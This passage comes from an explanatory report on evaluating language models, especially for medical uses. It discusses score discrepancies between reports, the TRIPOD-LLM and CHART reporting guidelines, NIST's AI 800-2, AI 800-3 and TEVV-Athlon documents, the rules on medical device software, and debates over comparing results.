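Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually have no second score to check against. Among the remaining pairs, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. The paper highlights the result from a narrower set of 181 groups in which different organisations had reported the same metric. Scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of these groups (51.9%). Neither the 7.2% nor the 51.9% figure accounts for chance, and a six-point gap can arise by chance on a test as short as GPQA Diamond.

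The 12 people the team interviewed were generally positive about the cards, but a systematic study of how well people can use them is still to come.

### TRIPOD-LLM and CHART

Medical researchers have long used reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should include. Two of them now cover most studies of language models in medicine.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items divided into 50 subitems. It covers any health care study that develops, adjusts or tests a language model. Of the subitems, 32 apply to every such study, and the rest depend on the study's design or task. Only three entries in the checklist depend on the task, and only one of these, on how researchers prepared the text beforehand, is specific to summarisation. Studies of diagnosis and summarisation need different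 tests, but they can use almost the same form to report them.

*Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) has a narrower scope, covering studies that assess a chatbot's health advice or its summaries of medical evidence. The collaborative chose the guideline's 12 items and 39 subitems after two rounds of voting by 531 people and three expert meetings.

The table compares what the two guidelines require with what the schema can record.

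| Detail | *Every Eval Ever* | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name | Name, version and last date of training | Name, version and date of release or last update |
| Temperature | Optional | Required for most study designs | Not listed |
| Prompts | Optional | How researchers designed and chose them | Full text |
| When and where | Optional date | Date, for closed models | Day, city and country |
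| Model's answers | Optional | Whether the data are available | All of them |
| Raters | Judge model, if known | Qualifications, instructions and agreement | Number, background and whether they knew which chatbot they were rating |

The guidelines cover human raters much better than the schema does, which matters for the medical checklists because their scores depend on who does the rating. The schema's advantage is that software can read it, while comparing 100 papers that follow CHART still requires someone to read them all.

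The CHART Collaborative reviewed 137 chatbot studies published within a year of ChatGPT's release and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the test, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that they often omitted details of the data and prompts and seldom shared code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* reaches a similar conclusion about radiology. These reviews show that reporting is poor, but they don't show whether the guidelines improve it, since a study published before a guideline could not have followed it.

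Some researchers do use reporting guidelines. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, a study of diagnosis, includes a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist. Of two studies of information for patients, *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* follows CHART and *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information* follows TRIPOD-LLM. Because the guidelines differ, someone comparing these two studies might find the full prompts in the first but only an account of how researchers designed them in the second.

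A study of a chatbot that answers patients' questions can fall under both guidelines. The CHART Collaborative says its checklist does not apply if the study is a randomised trial, but encourages researchers to use it alongside CONSORT, the guideline for trials, until a special version is ready. Trials of AI also have CONSORT-AI, and studies of medical summaries have a separate checklist, MEDAI-LLM-SUMM. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* describes plans for another guideline, for qualitative research that uses language models.

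The groups behind these guidelines almost certainly know of one another, since Gary Collins and Giovanni Cacciamani co-wrote both TRIPOD-LLM and CHART. Separate guidelines make some sense because trials have to report details, such as how they assigned patients, that don't apply to chatbot studies. But every study has to identify its model, and researchers would save effort if all the guidelines shared one set of fields for this. General AI testing has a milder version of the problem, as OpenEval, a separate archive with more than 8 million model responses, has its own schema.

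### Good records of bad tests

An evaluation record can be complete even if the test is worthless. A program that always chose A could have scored perfectly on the faulty first version of Manik and Wang's benchmark, and its record could still have had every field filled in. The CHART Collaborative makes the same distinction when it calls its checklist "a reporting guideline rather than a critical appraisal tool".

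A common format also cannot make two evaluations measure the same construct. If one hospital reports an accuracy of 0.90 for summaries and another reports 0.90 for diagnoses, readers could tell from good records that they shouldn't compare the two figures, but no extra field would let them convert one into the other.

Item-level data are the most valuable part of the format because they let readers check a score and analyze the results in other ways. Anyone who looked through the answers to Manik and Wang's 500 questions could have noticed that they were all A. A hospital could also count the missed emergencies in two diagnostic systems' results and apply its own weights, even if the only score the original testers reported was overall accuracy.

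Privacy and the risk that developers will train on published questions make these data hardest to share where hospitals need them most. Public records may therefore be least complete for the most realistic medical tests.

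## NIST and the standardising of procedure instead of tests

Two hospitals can record their results in the same format even if they built different tests. NIST, the US standards institute, has tried to standardise the earlier stage of designing and running a test. In *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft for a workshop, NIST staff wrote that they did not think it possible to develop "a single and meaningful evaluation" for all of AI.

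AI has many applications, people use each one in many settings, and they may want to measure several properties of each system. NIST could not write a separate test for every combination, so it planned to study measurement itself and to build tests only where the need was greatest.

NIST knew the difficulties well, having run hundreds of evaluations since it began testing fingerprint systems in the late 1960s. But its statement covered robots and face recognition as well as language, so it is only indirect evidence against a single framework for language models, which would have less to cover. NIST's position has changed little since. Its web page *SI measurement and evaluation*, which now uses "super intelligence" for AI, explains that each quality, such as safety or reliability, needs its own set of measurements, and that the right way to measure it can change with the context.

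NIST still runs shared tests in selected fields. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a programme launched in July will start with quantum science, genomics and public safety. The models do not see the test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. For other fields, NIST has mostly written guidance that people can use to build their own tests.

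### From a concept to a score

The case for standardising the procedure comes partly from social science. In 2024, Wallach and colleagues complained that machine-learning researchers jump from a vague idea to a test. They adapted their alternative from political science, where scholars have to measure things like democracy. It separates four levels: a broad concept, a precise definition, an instrument that applies the definition, and the measurements the instrument produces. The table applies these levels to two medical tasks.

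| Level | Summarising a record | Suggesting diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Precise definition | Every statement matches the record | The patient's disease is among the first three suggestions |
| Instrument | A doctor checks each sentence against the chart | Software looks for the confirmed diagnosis in the list |
| Measurement | 28 of 30 sentences match | The disease is second on the list |

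Separating the levels helps locate the source of a disagreement. If two doctors disagree about whether a summary that contains a reasonable inference is accurate, they may be using different definitions of accuracy, which a better instrument won't resolve. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related proposal that testers also state the amount and the population, which helps identify another kind of mismatch. An average over all patients and an average over patients with kidney disease are different measurements, even if the definition of accuracy is the same.

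Many of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed skipped at least one of these steps, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some of the other benchmarks may be good, but readers cannot tell which.

### Guidance on existing benchmarks

NIST's first document on evaluation procedure for language models was AI 800-2, a draft on benchmarks that software can run and score. NIST announced it on January 30, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff. Its three groups of practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

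Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes some of the practices. An evaluator should define the objective before choosing a benchmark, and weigh comparability, resemblance to real use and cost when designing the procedure. The evaluator should then qualify any claims based on the results. A bank and a hospital could both follow these practices while using entirely different test questions.

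NAAIMES, the network of nine governments and the European Union, built on this draft to write its own guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed the guidance, its first on best practice, in time for a July meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for independent testers who use existing benchmarks, and it still cites AI 800-2 as a draft. Some of its instructions, such as defining the construct precisely and measuring its parts separately, closely match the recommendations of Bean and colleagues.

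The members agreed on a more flexible idea of comparability than HELM's. According to NAAIMES, testers should score all models' answers the same way, but they don't always have to use the same prompts. A company that wants to know whether its existing prompt works with a new model should keep the prompt fixed. A tester who wants to measure a model's best performance should look for a prompt that suits that model. Since the choice of prompt can change which model scores higher, two testers could follow the guidance correctly and rank the same models differently.

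The network also wants to stop testers from adjusting prompts until the score looks good. It recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompt, and 20–30% for the final score. This protects against a misleading result but leaves fewer questions for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, the science exam with 198 questions, a quarter would be about 50. The score of a model that got 80% of them right would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, too wide to separate most leading models. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each set usually matters more.

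The network's guidance leaves out much of what a hospital would need. It does not cover building a new test, interpreting the results, or judging whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level. It also excludes tests of agents, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, studies of how models tend to behave, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. The trials in which doctors diagnosed patients with and without a model were uplift studies, and the physicians who rated summaries were making expert judgements. A hospital could follow the guidance in full and have neither kind of evidence.

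NIST has begun to cover one of the missing areas. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft on November 24, open for comment until February 22.

### Two meanings of accuracy

The finished report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes two statistical quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the set.

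Imagine a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. To estimate its generalized accuracy, a tester has to treat the 100 questions as a sample:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

This gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 0.04, so the plausible range is about 72% to 88%.

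The distinction can change which model appears to be better. If a second model always gets 84 of the same questions right, it is certainly better on this benchmark. But it may get 12 right that the first model gets wrong, and 8 wrong that the first gets right. That difference could easily be chance, so the second model might have no advantage on new questions. Buyers usually need to account for this possibility, although a developer who only wants to report a score on the benchmark can ignore it.

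Keller and colleagues also applied a generalized linear mixed model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. This method estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, much as item response theory does. It often gives a narrower range of uncertainty than a simple average, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

The method can also distinguish two patterns of failure that look the same in an average. NIST's *New Report*, which announced AI 800-3, compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. In one, the models solve word problems about small tables, and in the other they judge whether logical arguments are valid. A model's results on any one question were more consistent from try to try on the table problems than on the logic problems, but they varied more between questions.

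If a hospital found the first pattern in a summariser, it could look for the kinds of record that the program always gets wrong and have doctors summarise those. With the second pattern, generating each summary several times might help, but staff could not predict which attempts would fail. The Princeton researchers make the same point in their comment on AI 800-2 and argue that testers should run every task several times.

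Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those on the benchmark. A hospital can't use a better statistical model of a science exam to learn how well a language model summarises charts. NIST also says that no formula for measuring performance suits every evaluation, so the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

### TEVV-Athlon in four stages

AI 200-2 is the broadest of the three documents. It covers every type of AI and is meant to measure what happens when people use a system. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft of AI 200-2 in August, with comments open until October 6. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation puts its system through a set of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks. The Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

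Marks (2026) names the four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. An invented example shows how they might work when a hospital tests a program that summarises records for emergency doctors.

1. **Articulate and organize.** The hospital writes down its objective, which is that doctors should spend less time reading charts and treat patients just as safely. It also decides who will run the test and what decision depends on it.
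2. **Define and construct.** Staff define "safely" as not missing any fact that would change the treatment. They plan two Events: a run on 200 old charts, and a simulation in which doctors handle 40 written cases with the summary and 40 similar ones with only the chart. The Tools are a checklist of needed facts and a timer. The Blocks are missing facts, invented statements and time.
3. **Apply and measure.** The summaries contain 92% of the needed facts, and 3% of them contain an invented statement. Doctors miss an important fact in three cases with the summary and two without it. They save an average of four minutes per case.
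4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** The hospital works out what these numbers can support. Three misses against two is too small a difference to show that the summaries are dangerous, and 40 cases are too few to show that they are safe. It could run a larger simulation, or introduce the program but have doctors check allergies and current medicines in the chart.

To test a program that suggests diagnoses, the hospital could follow the same four stages. It would replace the checklist of facts with a list of confirmed diagnoses, and missed emergencies would be one of the Blocks. The procedure is universal in this sense, but the hospital makes every decision that determines the result, including how many mistakes to accept.

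Using several Events has a clear advantage over relying on one score, because the run on old charts would not show what doctors miss when they trust a summary. NIST's earlier ARIA programme similarly combined model tests, attempts to make the model fail and field trials. A NIST division chief says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe how well a system performs.

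Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, thinks the lack of a standard list of tests is a strength. He points to NIST's discussion of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being good once people make it a target. If every hospital had to reach 90% on the same benchmark, developers would train their models to do so. Marks expects auditors and executives to turn TEVV-Athlon into a checklist anyway, because they want consistency and evidence that someone did the work.

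### ISO, IEC and the slow route to a standard

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but companies and governments often write international standards into contracts and rules. ISO and IEC, which publish many of those standards, have a technical specification on testing AI systems, TS 42119-2, which adapts their general software testing standards.

NIST wants to contribute a broader standard, and its 2025 outline for one, the "zero draft", prescribes no particular tests. NIST says the document should fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards and help people apply them. In the outline, NIST accepts that some qualities can be tested in theory but not in practice. For example, testing whether a model reduces deaths in primary care would be impractical if the trial needed more than 100,000 patients.

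Progress has been slow. NIST asked for comments on the outline of the testing document by September 2025, and in August 2026 its project page still listed the document as an outline. A companion document, on how to describe models and datasets, had reached the public draft stage. Once the testing document is complete, a standards organisation still has to take it up, and NIST expects the text to change in the process.

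### Medical software and its intended use

Health regulators already vary their demands according to what a product is for. In the United States, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes some exceptions. One covers software that gives clinicians recommendations, provided, among other conditions, that it does not analyse medical images and that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation for themselves. Another covers certain functions for storing and displaying patients' records, but only if the maker does not intend them to interpret the records for diagnosis or treatment.

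A program that summarizes a patient's chart might qualify for the exception for records, although choosing which facts matter involves some interpretation. It would have a much weaker case if its maker advertised that it finds diseases doctors have overlooked. A program that suggests diagnoses would need the exception for recommendations, and might not get it if doctors couldn't see the reasons for its suggestions.

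The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sorts software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally belongs in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess software in class IIa or higher before it goes on sale. The regulation does not cover software with no medical purpose.

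A program that might miss a heart attack could therefore be placed in the highest class, while one that drafts appointment letters from the same charts might need no assessment. A summariser could fall anywhere between them, depending largely on whether its maker presents it as a guide to treatment. All three products could run on the same language model. Neither law sets a required benchmark score for the model, so the maker still has to decide which tests would support its claims.

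### The objection that nobody can compare the results

If every organisation adapts the procedure, the results may be of little use to anyone else. One hospital might report that 3% of its program's summaries contain invented details, and another that its program saves doctors four minutes per case. Even if both followed TEVV-Athlon carefully, a third hospital could not tell from these results which program is better.

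Several comments on NIST's work ask for evaluations to share more content. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups, supports AI 800-2 but calls leaving the objectives open a weakness. The alliance had tested whether several language models steered homebuyers towards different areas based on race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when the evaluator chooses what to measure, and that a well-run test can miss discrimination if nobody decided to look for it.

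The groups want shared benchmarks for housing, lending, health care and other fields, and stricter standards for systems in all of them. Combining a universal procedure with common tests inside each field would make some results comparable without requiring a single test for mortgages and medical records. The common tests would need careful checking. When the groups audited their own data by hand, they found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

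The Princeton researchers want a common list of qualities instead. They ask NIST to have evaluators measure four kinds of reliability alongside accuracy:

- **consistency**, or whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- **robustness**, for example to a change in the wording of a request
- **predictability**, or whether the system can tell when it is likely to fail
- **safety**, or how much damage its failures cause

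They tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 in more than 500 runs, and found that accuracy had risen steadily while overall reliability had improved only slightly. Aviation regulators set reliability targets according to how serious a failure would be, and the researchers suggest doing something similar for AI. A hospital might then accept a summariser that is right 90% of the time if a doctor checks its output, but not if no one does.

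*2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), an earlier submission from Hugging Face, goes further and calls for results that hold across fields and tasks, which is much harder to achieve than a shared list of qualities.

The usual reply to the demand for comparability is that measurements must be valid before they are worth comparing. For example, the Princeton researchers' study used a customer service simulation called τ-bench, which had mistakes in its answer key. When a model was right and confident but the key was wrong, the test made the model look overconfident. Although all the models took the same test, these mistakes distorted their results. After the researchers removed the questions with known mistakes, nearly every model's predictability score improved.

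This reply is right about bad tests, but it doesn't remove the need for comparison. A hospital choosing between three summarisers can run its own test on all three, so it doesn't need anyone else's results. A small clinic with no staff to run a test has to rely on results from elsewhere, and so does a regulator checking whether products are improving. Both need tests that are valid for their purpose and similar enough for the results to be compared.

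Many organisations may also be unable to carry out a demanding procedure. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products with existing language models, in fields including health care, law and education. The interviewees' methods began with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges whether the answers seem right. The researchers defend this informal judgement as a necessary response to unpredictable models. They also cite a study of Microsoft in which teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, and 46.5% reported choosing their measures ad hoc.

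The paper's title refers to a problem that arises after testing, when a team may know that its product gives poor answers but not whether the prompt, the software that finds relevant documents, or the model itself caused them. A comparable score would not identify the cause. If a hospital's summariser omits allergies, for instance, knowing that it ranks fourth of ten won't help staff find out whether the program received the page that lists them.

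van der Maden and colleagues conclude that researchers should help teams make their existing methods more systematic instead of designing more frameworks. The sample is small, and the interviews took place in early 2025, before any of NIST's three documents appeared, so they can't show whether the guidance helps. A fair trial would give one group of product teams the TEVV-Athlon guide and let another group carry on as before, then compare how many serious faults each group found and fixed.
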